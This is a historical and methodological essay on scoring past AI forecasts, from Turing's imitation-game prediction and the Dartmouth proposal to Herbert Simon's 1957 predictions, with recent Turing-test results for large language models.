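# Predictions about AI from the 1950s to the 2000s, scored against what happened

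## How an old forecast can be scored fairly

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to get machines to do things for which people need intelligence. Its name comes from the proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. People had begun predicting what such machines would do, and when, some years before that, and they still do. Researchers predicted that machines would become chess champions, translate languages and match the human mind. Governments and companies paid for some of the work because of these hopes, while critics predicted that it would stall or that machines would never be able to do certain things.

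Many of the predicted dates have now passed. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, went back to the original predictions and read them in context because he often met the argument that AI researchers always promise too much, and that present forecasts are therefore probably too optimistic as well. He found a good deal of over-optimism between 1956 and 1973, but also that later writers commonly exaggerate what the best-known predictions of those years implied. Whether the record supports the argument therefore depends quite heavily on how one scores the predictions, and scoring them takes some knowledge of what the forecasters were trying to build.

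### The field from the 1950s to the 2000s

Two approaches to AI competed from the start. Symbolic AI programs manipulate symbols using rules written by people. A neural network is a system of simple connected units that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of its connections. Symbolic AI initially won more money and prestige, and people working on it made most of the famous early forecasts.

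Much of their work treated solving a problem as a search. The program lists the possible first steps, then the steps that could follow each of those, and so on until some sequence solves the problem. Heuristic search uses rules of thumb to skip most of the possibilities. Without these rules, the program runs into the combinatorial explosion, where the number of possibilities grows so fast with the size of the problem that nobody can examine them all.

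Suppose a player has 30 legal moves at every turn, roughly as in chess. Looking two moves ahead means considering 30 × 30 = 900 sequences. Six moves ahead there are 729 million, and ten moves ahead about 590 trillion. A computer that checks a million sequences a second finishes the six-move search in 12 minutes and the ten-move search in about 19 years. A computer a thousand times faster can search only two moves further in the same time. A rule of thumb that keeps only three moves at each turn cuts the ten-move search to 59,049 sequences, which takes a fraction of a second, but the rule must never discard the good move.

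The British mathematician James Lighthill (1973), who reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council, identified the failure to account for the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the field's disappointments. A program's success on a toy problem was very little evidence that it could handle the full-sized one.

Expectations for AI were high in two periods. In the first, which Muehlhauser dates from 1956 to about 1973, some leading researchers thought that human-level machine intelligence, a machine able to do about the full range of human intellectual work, might be only a couple of decades off. The second, in the early 1980s, was mostly about narrower goals. Companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply rules from human specialists to a narrow field such as configuring computer orders, and Japan, the United States and Britain all launched large public programmes.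 A 1983 forecast of a useful product should therefore not be marked wrong because machines still lacked human-level intelligence in 1993.

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall after expectations were not met. Nobody seriously disputes that one began in the late 1980s. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) recalls that when she finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to keep the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

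Many accounts place an earlier AI winter between 1974 and 1980, but its extent is disputed. Funding certainly fell in places. American funding for machine translation ended after a damning official review in 1966, Lighthill's report hurt British research, and in 1973 Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency from paying for work without a direct military use. But *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023), by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, reports that membership of the main American computing society's special interest group on AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Membership doesn't measure funding, and Haigh allows that the few elite laboratories may have suffered, so this was probably a funding squeeze at the top of a growing field. For scoring purposes, a fall in funding is evidence about the mood of sponsors and does not by itself show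 that any particular forecast failed.

Neural networks became popular again around 2010. Mitchell attributes their return to huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods, and credits the networks with all the major advances of the next decade.

### What the forecaster actually said

Scoring starts with the forecast's original wording and the sentences around it. Muehlhauser often found discrepancies between primary and secondary sources. Some of the most quoted forecasts, including ones by Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, look different in context or rest on doubtful reporting.

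At a conference in 1984, the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott described a future in which, five years on, companies lose interest in AI, funding disappears and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter". Mitchell quotes a shortened version of the passage as a warning and notes that a winter set in about five years later. Anyone who knew only that version might score McDermott as a pessimist who got the date right. But in the full transcript, published in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), he introduces the scenario as a worst case and adds that he does not think it very likely, "nor even a milder version of it". He still wanted his colleagues to take precautions. If he made a forecast at all, it was that the winter would probably not come.

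The next step is to decide what kind of statement the forecast was. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) proposed four types in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* and explained them in an online essay, *AI prediction case study 1*. Some predictions give a date for a milestone. Scenarios are predictions of what will follow if some condition holds, such as mass unemployment if human-level AI is cheap and easily copied. Plans are claims that a specific course of action will reach a specific goal. The rest are claims about the field or its obstacles, including claims that something is impossible.

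Dated forecasts, conditional forecasts, plans and research goals need to be scored differently. A dated forecast is scored at its date. A conditional forecast is scored only if its condition was met. If a researcher promised a translating machine by 1975, given ten million dollars a year, and the money never arrived, the forecast has not failed. A plan is scored on whether anybody carried it out as described and whether it then worked. A research goal ("we shall try to make machines use language") promises only effort, so it is a mistake to score it as a forecast of success.

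The same rules apply to pessimistic forecasts. "No machine will do this by 2000" can be scored like any other dated forecast. "No machine will ever do this" has no deadline, so it can be proved wrong once a machine does it but can never be fully confirmed.

### Deciding what would count

Scoring is fairest when the scorer fixes the standard of success before looking at what happened, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose the standard that gives the verdict they want. The vague wording of old forecasts makes this hard. Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, published by Open Philanthropy, cites a 1964 prediction that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a program that did well only on IQ tests would qualify, or one that beat people at chess. Another forecast from 1964 had a central store of data "with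 wide access" coming into use between 1971 and 1991. The internet comfortably met that forecast if wide access means thousands of people by 1991, but not if it means billions.

A workable rule for scoring a vague forecast is to list the readings that a sensible person of the time could have intended. If they all lead to the same verdict, the vagueness doesn't affect the score. If the verdicts differ, the forecast should be marked "cannot be scored", perhaps with a note giving the verdict for each reading.

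Old forecasts also tend not to state how confident the forecaster was. If an event hadn't happened by 1990, that refutes a forecaster who called it certain by then, but not one who gave it a fifty-fifty chance. Some forecasts were also easier than others. A critic who said every year that nothing dramatic would happen in the next twelve months would have built up a good record without knowing much about computers, so we should be careful about ranking forecasters by their number of hits. We can't correct for this exactly, because nobody polled ordinary educated people alongside the experts to show what an uninformed guess would have scored.

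### The verdict and the lateness ratio

At its deadline, a forecast gets one of four verdicts: met, partly met, missed, or cannot be scored. Suppose a researcher wrote in 1960 that by 1970 a machine would type out any doctor's dictation as accurately as a secretary. If the 1970 machine could do this only for one doctor speaking slowly from a list of two hundred words, "partly met" seems generous but defensible. If it could do nothing of the kind, the forecast was missed.

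"Missed" covers a great deal, though. The thing may have turned up two years late, or it may still not exist. The lateness ratio tells these apart. The horizon of a forecast is the number of years between its making and the date it names, and

lateness ratio = (year achieved − year of forecast) ÷ (year named − year of forecast).

If the dictation machine first appears in 2000, it took 40 years against a horizon of 10, and the ratio is 4. A ratio of 1 means on time, and anything below 1 means early. Here is that case with three others, all invented:

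| Forecast made | Year named | Year achieved | Verdict | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1970 | 1968 | Met | 0.8 |
| 1960 | 1970 | 2000 | Missed | 4 |
| 1950 | 1990 | 2020 | Missed | 1.75 |
| 1960 | 1970 | Not by the end of 2026 | Missed | More than 6.6 |

The forecasts with ratios of 4 and 1.75 were both off by thirty years. Scoring by ratio favors the 1950 forecast, on the view that a thirty-year error is worse when predicting ten years ahead than when predicting forty years ahead.

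For something not yet achieved, the ratio is only a lower bound. The last forecast in the table was for ten years. At the end of 2026 it is 66 years old, so its ratio is at least 6.6, and that figure rises by 0.1 each year. If the machine arrives in 2040, the final ratio will be 8, and if it never arrives, there will be no final ratio. An average over only the things that were achieved therefore leaves out the worst misses and makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were.

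The ratio is also harsh on short horizons, since a one-year forecast that slips by a single year scores 2. It also depends on which year counts as the year of success, which people often dispute. It is better to give both ratios when two years are defensible, and to give a ratio for each end of the range when the forecaster named a range of years.

### Why memory is a poor witness

Hindsight bias can distort a forecaster's later account of what an unclear prediction meant. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, define it as the tendency of people who know how something turned out to think it was easier to predict than it seemed beforehand. They distinguish three levels: people misremember their earlier judgement ("I said it would happen"), come to see the outcome as inevitable, and come to believe that they personally could have foreseen it.

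*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) measured how people misremember their own forecasts. Early in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students at two Israeli universities to give probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of President Nixon's coming visit to China or to the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. After the trips, they asked the students without warning to repeat their original numbers, or to reconstruct them if they had forgotten. For things they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students generally recalled higher probabilities than they had given, with the share rising from 67 per cent after two weeks to 84 per cent after three to six months. On a line fitted to typical answers, an outcome that a student had first rated at 20 per cent was remembered as roughly 60 per cent.

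The effect was much weaker for things that the students believed had not happened. Only 57 per cent remembered giving lower estimates than they had, which is hard to tell from chance. The embarrassing AI forecasts are mostly about things that did not happen on time, so the experiment doesn't show that the forecasters must have remembered their predictions as more cautious than they were. But the forecasters were recalling them after decades, with reputations at stake, and usually without a questionnaire on file to check against.

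In an interview published in 1997, Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that around 1970 he had shared the "realism" of his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system was four to four hundred years away. Muehlhauser could find no record of Minsky endorsing this view before 1981, or of McCarthy saying anything similar before 1977. Minsky may have remembered correctly, but there is no way to tell, so what he wrote at the time has to count for more.

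Hindsight affects the scorer too. The scorer may use everything known today to decide whether a forecast came true, but whether it was reasonable depends on what its author could have known at the time. Roese and Vohs give the example of a doctor accused of missing a tumour on an old X-ray after a later X-ray has made the tumour obvious. The later X-ray should guide the patient's treatment now, but it shouldn't be used to judge the doctor. Likewise, a forecaster in 1957 could have been wrong without being foolish, and a forecast that came true could have been a lucky guess.

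### Result and method

Many forecasts predict both what machines will do and how they will do it. Suppose the researcher with the dictation machine had also predicted that it would use rules written by phonetics experts, but the machine of 2000 instead learned from thousands of hours of recordings. The machine arrived, with a ratio of 4, but the predicted method did not produce it. Giving the whole forecast a single mark would mean either crediting the researcher with a method that failed or ignoring the machine's arrival.

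Scoring the date separately from the method matters because the date usually depended on the method. A researcher who expected success in ten years was generally extrapolating from the recent progress of his own programs. If a quite different method eventually succeeded, even a correct date was in large part luck.

This happened to the field on a large scale. Haigh notes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that a leading 1983 textbook took only two sentences to dismiss learning programs that start from a random network, saying that none had succeeded. Descendants of that approach now recognise speech and translate between languages, tasks that earlier researchers had expected to handle with hand-written rules. Critics' forecasts also need separate scores for the method and the outcome. A critic who argued in 1965 that hand-written rules would never produce good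 translation may have been right about the rules, but was wrong if he concluded that no machine would ever translate well.

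## Turing's forecast for the year 2000 and the Dartmouth proposal

The best-known early forecast comes from Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question whether machines can think, which he thought too meaningless to discuss, with a game. In the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man and a woman, and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to pass for the woman. Then a machine takes the man's place. Later in the paper the machine's opponent is a man, and most people since have understood the game as a contest between a machine and a person over which seems human.

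Turing believed that "in about fifty years' time" people would be able to program computers with about a billion bits of storage to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He also thought that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

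Turing's figure of 70 per cent is not very demanding, because an interrogator who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The machine has to pass for the human in three games out of ten. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that this figure isn't the pass mark of the test. A machine passes the test if interrogators are wrong as often with it as they are with the man who imitates a woman, so it could meet the forecast and still fail.

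### How Turing arrived at his numbers

Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. Turing inclined to the low end and supposed that most of this storage was used for visual impressions, so he would have been surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10^9 bits, "at any rate against a blind man". He put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9 bits. The computer he worked with at Manchester held about 165,000 bits, but he thought 10^7 was practicable with the techniques of 1950. He thought machines probably didn't need to be any faster, because the parts that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do.

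The remaining task was to write the program. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so a billion digits would take a million days of work. Sixty people sharing the job would each work about 16,700 days, or 333 days a year for fifty years. Turing said they would have to work steadily and throw nothing away. The calculation shows only that the job was not absurdly large. It is not the source of the forecast's fifty years, because sixty is simply the number of workers needed to finish in that time.

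Turing wanted a quicker method than hiring sixty programmers. He proposed writing a program for something like a child's mind and then teaching it, partly with rewards and punishments and partly through language. He expected that the machine's teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside it. He also admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

Within two years Turing sounded less sure. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) prints a letter from about June 1951 in which he told the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley that imitating a brain probably needed immensely more storage than anyone had, "and possibly more than we shall ever have". He wrote that there might instead be enough storage, but that people might not find the right program.

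In January 1952 the BBC broadcast a discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), in which Turing described a version of the test where a machine had to fool a considerable proportion of a jury. He declined to say whether any machine could do it. When the mathematician Max Newman suggested that a machine would have to wait a long time to stand any chance with no questions barred, Turing agreed and said it would take at least a hundred years. Newman also complained that a program to analyse chess completely would be easy to write but would run for thousands of millions of years. Turing answered that this "time factor" would involve all the real technical difficulty, which seems inconsistent with his earlier view that computers were fast enough.

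The hundred-year estimate doesn't strictly contradict the fifty-year one, because fooling three interrogators in ten for five minutes is much easier than withstanding every question a determined person can think of. But if Turing had the same game in mind both times, he had doubled his estimate in under two years and did not hold very firmly to the date in the 1950 paper.

### The verdict in 2000

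By 2000, the forecast about the game had clearly failed. From 1991, programs competed every year for the Loebner Prize, a contest modelled on the imitation game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the entrants of the first decade came nowhere near Turing's standard, and fairly unsubtle questions exposed all of them. French (2000), in *The Turing Test*, described a field that had come to realise the "immense difficulties that still lie ahead". Lack of storage did not cause the failure, since a billion bits is 125 megabytes and an ordinary home computer in 2000 had a disk many times that size.

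Some people date the success to 2014, when a program called Eugene Goostman fooled 33 per cent of the judges at a competition. It posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave the judges a reason to excuse its poor English and gaps in knowledge. Taken at face value, the result meets Turing's figure with a lateness ratio of 1.28. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the trial was too small to show how an average interrogator would do, and notes that a program called PC Therapist had fooled half of its judges in 1991. Nobody believes that Turing's forecast came true that year, nine years early, but anyone who accepts Goostman's result on these terms should accept PC Therapist's too.

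### The tests of 2025 and 2026

Much better evidence came with large language models, neural networks that learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people online. Most of them played four games as the interrogator and four as the human witness. In each game, the interrogator used a split screen to chat with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person.

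The main models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 (parameters are the adjustable numbers that encode what a network has learned). In some games, the models were given only some background information and a brief instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. In others, they were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The older GPT-4o and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules, served as comparisons.

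Jones and Bergen reported win rates, the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human. Turing's measure is the share of correct identifications, which is 100 percent minus the win rate.

| System | Games | Machine's win rate | Right identifications | Among students | Among online participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 254 | 73% | 27% | 31% | 24% |
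| Llama 3.1 with persona | 247 | 56% | 44% | 55% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 123 | 38% | 62% | 74% | 53% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 141 | 36% | 64% | 72% | 58% |
| ELIZA | 133 | 23% | 77% | 82% | 73% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 125 | 21% | 79% | 83% | 75% |

With the persona, both models easily beat Turing's figure. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human far more often than they picked the actual human, which goes well beyond his forecast. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 still meets the figure, with interrogators identifying it correctly 64 per cent of the time, but this result is less secure. The students identified it correctly slightly more than 70 per cent of the time, and with 141 games the margin of error on the overall rate is about eight points either way.

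ELIZA doesn't meet Turing's figure, though its 73 per cent among the online participants is close despite the program's age. Some interrogators judged it human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. Nobody in 2000 would have had that expectation, so ELIZA's score partly reflects what people were used to by 2025. Interrogators mostly made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games, whereas Turing's sample questions include an addition and a chess problem.

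Gonçalves would probably count a persona as cheating. In a lecture of about 1951, Turing called it a "gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's experiences so that it grew into a form its makers had planned, and in 1950 he wanted the machine's human failings to come from learning, without special coaching. Gonçalves concludes that nobody has ever run a proper Turing test, and reads the 1950 paper as a thought experiment. This is a fair point about the test but a weaker objection to the forecast. Turing predicted that people would be able to program computers to play the game, and a written instruction to act like a shy young person is a kind of program. He also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his beliefs would come from waiting until the end of the century and "then doing the experiment described".

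The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2026. By then Jones and Bergen had added a replication with fifteen-minute conversations. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that the models could pass at that length too. Nearly 500 people took part across the experiments.

Other tests have had mixed results. Temtsin and colleagues (2025) ran a three-party game without a time limit, using the older GPT-4 Turbo, and nearly everyone spotted the machine. Jones and Bergen put the detection rate above 90 per cent for this study and another with older models. The missing time limit may not explain the difference, even though more questions give the machine more chances to make a mistake. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, also set no limit when they ran the game in Finnish in May 2026, and their games lasted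 30 to 100 minutes. They used ChatGPT 5.2, let the model write its own role instructions, and told it to match the length of the human's answers.

They had predicted that the Finns would do better than chance, because Finnish is scarce in training data and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In the final verdicts, 17 of the 36 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Thirty-six games is a small sample, but the result makes a true rate of 70 per cent unlikely. The judges went wrong most when they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. The age of the model and how the experimenters set it up therefore probably explain more of the disagreement than the length of the game.

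So the forecast about the game came true in 2025, 75 years after Turing made it, with a lateness ratio of 1.5. A looser standard would move the date to 2023 and the ratio to 1.46. That year, as Wellyanto and colleagues recount, more than 1.5 million people held two-minute chats with a single unseen partner and judged correctly in 60 per cent of the games against a bot. Kurzweil Technologies, the company of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, estimated before 2000 that Turing would prove late by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.4. Turing's remark of 1952 now looks too pessimistic, unless he meant a much harder test than an ordinary interrogator asking whatever came to mind.

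Turing's forecast of the machine's storage was less accurate. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format, Llama's 405 billion parameters take up about 6.5 trillion bits, roughly 6,500 times what Turing allowed. His allowance was itself about 6,000 times the storage of the Manchester computer. Even at 4 bits per parameter, they take up about 1,600 times his figure. Nobody in these tests was looking for the smallest program that would do, so a billion bits might still turn out to be enough, but on present evidence his figure was far too low. He had chosen the bottom of the range of estimates for the brain's storage capacity, and 6.5 trillion bits is in the middle of that range.

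Turing was also wrong about speed, at least for the method that worked. Llama uses all of its parameters to produce each word or part of a word. At a thousand operations a second, roughly the speed of the Manchester machine, each one would take about thirteen years.

The forecast about educated speech is harder to score. Scoring it would more or less require a poll, which nobody took in 2000, and Turing himself had dismissed a Gallup poll as a way to settle what "thinking" means. The forecast was probably wrong. In 2006 The New Atlantis published *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, an essay subtitled "On the fallacy of thinking computers", and philosophers still dispute whether language models understand anything. Gonçalves reads the two forecasts as one, taking the 30 per cent of mistakes to stand for a culture in which talk of thinking machines is normal. Events since 2025 are a reason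 to score them separately, because machines have met the first forecast and people still argue about the second.

### The Dartmouth proposal

Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, two of the organizers of the Dartmouth workshop, knew Turing's forecast. Gonçalves records that Shannon visited Turing in Manchester in October 1950, and that Shannon and McCarthy later asked him to contribute to a book they were editing, but he declined. In their preface, they wrote that no existing machine could even make a start on Turing's test, and gave the date he forecast as "within a few decades".

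The proposal was much less specific about dates. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM asked for ten men to study the subject for two months in the summer of 1956. They started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence "can in principle be so precisely described" that a machine could simulate it.

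The Dartmouth proposal listed seven topics. The first was automatic computers, including how to write programs that made full use of them. The second was how to get a computer to use a language, and the third was how to arrange artificial neurons so that they form concepts. The fourth was a theory of how much work a calculation takes, which was needed to rule out the inefficient method of trying every possible answer. The last three were self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creative thinking.

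The Dartmouth proposal described a project to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. It said "a significant advance" was possible on one or more of these problems if a carefully selected group worked on them together for a summer. The first statement is a research goal, while the second is a conditional forecast that requires such an advance on only one of the four problems.

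The condition was never met, if McCarthy's memory is right. In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy (1987) recalled asking the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 and getting $7,500, which he didn't think the group had even spent. The money came through in December, when most of the people he wanted had already made plans for the summer. Some never came, and nearly all the others came for short periods that didn't all overlap. There was "no real joint work", he wrote, and people already working on AI mostly continued what they were doing. He warned that he was relying on memory and had checked no documents, and he seems to have made at least one mistake, since he believed that Oliver Selfridge had signed the proposal, which carries only the other four names. But he had no obvious reason to play down his own workshop.

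The most impressive work shown at the Dartmouth workshop was developed independently of it. McCarthy remembered only two projects with results from running programs. Arthur Samuel was working at IBM on a program that learned to play checkers, and Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had already developed the Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems in logic.

Some later work did grow out of the meeting. Minsky suggested geometry as a subject in which a program could use a diagram to guide its reasoning, and by 1959 Herbert Gelernter at IBM had a working theorem prover. McCarthy took the idea of programs that work on lists of symbols from Newell, Simon and Shaw, and began the programming language Lisp in the autumn of 1958. He thought the meeting mattered most for giving the field its name and a public goal. When he and Minsky asked for an AI laboratory in 1958, they got an enthusiastic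 response where he would have expected a blank stare.

In *AI prediction case study 1*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh judge the proposal much more harshly. They class it as a plan resting on expert judgement and call its predictions "very wrong", because every task was much harder than the proposal claimed and none had been completed when they wrote. They grant that it was well thought out and that nobody in 1955 had solid grounds for calling the tasks unfeasible. Its proposers had a record of turning complicated problems into simple models that worked, and computers were already doing mathematics that previously only clever people could do.

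This seems to me too severe as a score, though a good diagnosis of the mood.

The Dartmouth proposal is closer to an industrial project estimate, with its scope, staff and schedule, as a reader of the essay suggested. It contains no claim that the tasks were easy or that anyone would finish them by the end of the summer or any other date. Ten people and two months were very little for making headway on language or abstraction, which suggests that the proposers underestimated the work. As a forecast, it belongs under "cannot be scored" because the group never worked together for a summer, as the plan described.

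The complaint that none of the tasks had been completed is also out of date, since interrogators in 2025 could not reliably tell a machine's use of language from a person's. The machines used networks of artificial neurons, the third topic on the proposal's list. The proposal said only that there were partial results on this topic and that it needed more theoretical work. Nobody first wrote down the precise description of language that the conjecture seemed to require, although a model's 405 billion learned parameters might count as one.

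### Programs before machines

Turing and the Dartmouth group both saw programming as the main obstacle to machine intelligence. Turing called the problem "mainly one of programming" and thought that engineering would probably keep up. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledged that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but thought the major obstacle was that people couldn't write programs that made full use of those machines. The IBM 701, which Rochester had helped to design, had a memory of 73,728 bits. *AI prediction case study 1* observes that anyone who hoped for intelligence from computers of that size was assuming that most of the brain's processing is wasted, which was not obviously right or wrong at the time.

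Turing and the Dartmouth proposal were right that nobody knew how to write the program. Computers passed Turing's billion bits before 2000 and still couldn't hold a conversation. People eventually succeeded by writing a comparatively short program that learns, rather than setting down the instructions for conversation one by one. This was closer to Turing's idea of a child machine than to his plan for sixty programmers, and it needed thousands of times more storage than he had allowed, as well as far more speed. Capacity was therefore a much larger part of the problem than Turing or the Dartmouth group thought. For anyone who believed the machines were nearly good enough, it was natural to estimate the date from how fast clever people could write programs, and on that basis fifty years for sixty people, or a summer for ten to make a start, did not look unreasonable.

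## Simon, Minsky and Good on machines that could do any human work

Turing and the Dartmouth group thought the main obstacle to machine intelligence was writing the program. By 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell believed they had begun to write it. On 14 November that year, Simon addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), presents the ideas as joint work.

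Operations researchers use mathematics to plan things like production schedules. Simon told them that their methods had mostly dealt with well-structured problems, which can be put into numbers and solved by a known procedure, but that most of an executive's decisions are ill-structured. He said there was now the beginning of a theory of how people solve ill-structured problems by heuristic search, and that any large, fast computer could be programmed to show intuition, insight and learning.

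### Four predictions for 1967

The blog Conversable Economist reprints much of the address, including Simon's evidence. One program had learned to distinguish the letters O and A. The Logic Theorist found proofs in logic, and its makers were also using it to predict how people behave when looking for a proof. One computer designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, another played a fair game of checkers, and several could play rudimentary chess. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music, and "a competent judge" had told Simon that the music was aesthetically interesting. Simon warned that there were still very few successful programs of this kind.

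On the strength of these programs and the pace of research, he predicted that within ten years:

1. a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition";
2. a digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
3. a digital computer would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value";
4. psychologists would express most of their theories as computer programs, or as qualitative statements about what such programs are like.

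Simon added that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had handled. This last claim can't be scored because it has no deadline. Muehlhauser finds it unclear what Simon meant, but thinks that, next to the ten-year predictions, it sounds as if Simon expected this within the next few decades.

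The numbered predictions all had a deadline of November 1967. The chess prediction came true in 1997, 30 years late, and the theorem prediction also missed its deadline.

### Music and psychology

Simon himself counted the music prediction as a success. In the Omni magazine interview *Herbert A. Simon* (Stewart, 1994), he said he had played several professional musicians records of the Illiac Suite and the Computer Cantata, both composed with a computer at Illinois, without telling them what the music was. He said they found it aesthetically interesting, and pointed out that he had never said it had to be great music.

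Simon predicted in 1957 that critics would accept a computer's music as having considerable value, but in 1994 he remembered predicting only "music of aesthetic interest". By that looser standard the prediction had come true before he made it, since he told his audience in Pittsburgh that a competent judge already found the ILLIAC's music interesting. By the original wording it probably missed, though nobody seems to have surveyed critics in 1967. Later programs came closer. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon took a piece by David Cope's composing program for genuine Bach. If that counts, the lateness ratio is 4, but the audience was judging whether Bach wrote the piece, and Simon's prediction was about whether critics would value the music.

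Simon's prediction about psychology followed from his view that a program simulating a person's thinking is a psychological theory, in the same sense that a set of equations is a theory in physics. If psychologists came to agree, they would write their theories as programs.

Most theories in psychology had not taken the form of computer programs by 1967. In *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein reviewed the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder George Miller favored the new approach. They found few papers on computer simulation in the 1960s, and the center had still run no simulations of thinking by 1969. Its computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week in 1965–66, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Simon recalled that even at his own university, most of the younger psychologists "did not become believers".

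Gigerenzer and Goldstein judge that the prediction failed. They think psychologists accepted the idea that the mind is a computer only once they had computers of their own, from the late 1970s, and Simon found their explanation convincing. The prediction's second half is very loose, because almost any theory that describes thinking as information processing could pass as a qualitative statement about programs. Read that way, the prediction might have come true for the study of thinking around 1980, with a ratio of 2.3. But Simon had said most theories in psychology, which also includes the study of emotion, personality and social life. In 1994 he allowed that one could "quibble about the word *most*". That concedes rather a lot, because the prediction would have been easy to meet without that word.

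### Bellman's objection and Simon's defence

Richard Bellman, the mathematician who invented dynamic programming, attacked the address in 1958. His *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* opens with sarcastic advice for anyone who wants honour as a prophet in his own time: "Never make negative predictions." He also considered it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully explaining what those words mean when applied to machines.

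Simon and Newell's *Letter to the Editor—Reply* summed up his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered them in turn. They defended their vocabulary, saying they had offered no special definitions because the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans" (quoted in Gigerenzer and Goldstein).

Bellman was right that the predictions were incorrect, at least about dates. His complaint about words is harder to settle, but it raised a practical problem. Someone who hears that a machine already thinks will naturally suppose that only more of the same is needed, but in 1957 people used "think" to describe a program that could find proofs in one branch of logic.

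Simon never withdrew the predictions. When the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport wrote to ask where the chess prediction had appeared, Simon replied by email that he regarded all four as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said he would make them again for the same reasons, and added, "Some people never seem to learn" (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Rapaport and Simon, 1998). In 1994 he had admitted to only one error, on chess, where he was off "by a factor of four". His defence has some merit, because computers later did most of what he listed, but he had given a date, and on the original wording he probably missed it for all four predictions.

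### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's most quoted forecast, made in 1960, was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". It was reprinted in 1965, but the twenty years run from 1960, so the deadline was 1980.

The sentence comes from a passage about which jobs people would have twenty years later. Simon's answer relied on comparative advantage, the economic principle that work should go to whoever is *relatively* better at it. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes an example from another essay Simon published in 1960. Suppose computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. An hour of computer time then saves a thousand hours of human work on arithmetic but only a hundred on dictation. As long as computer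 time is scarce, computers should do the arithmetic and people should take the dictation, even though computers are far faster at both.

Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in work that requires handling rough surroundings flexibly, such as operating earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem solving, and in services that depend on face-to-face contact. Muehlhauser concludes that it isn't so clear Simon was predicting human-level machine intelligence.

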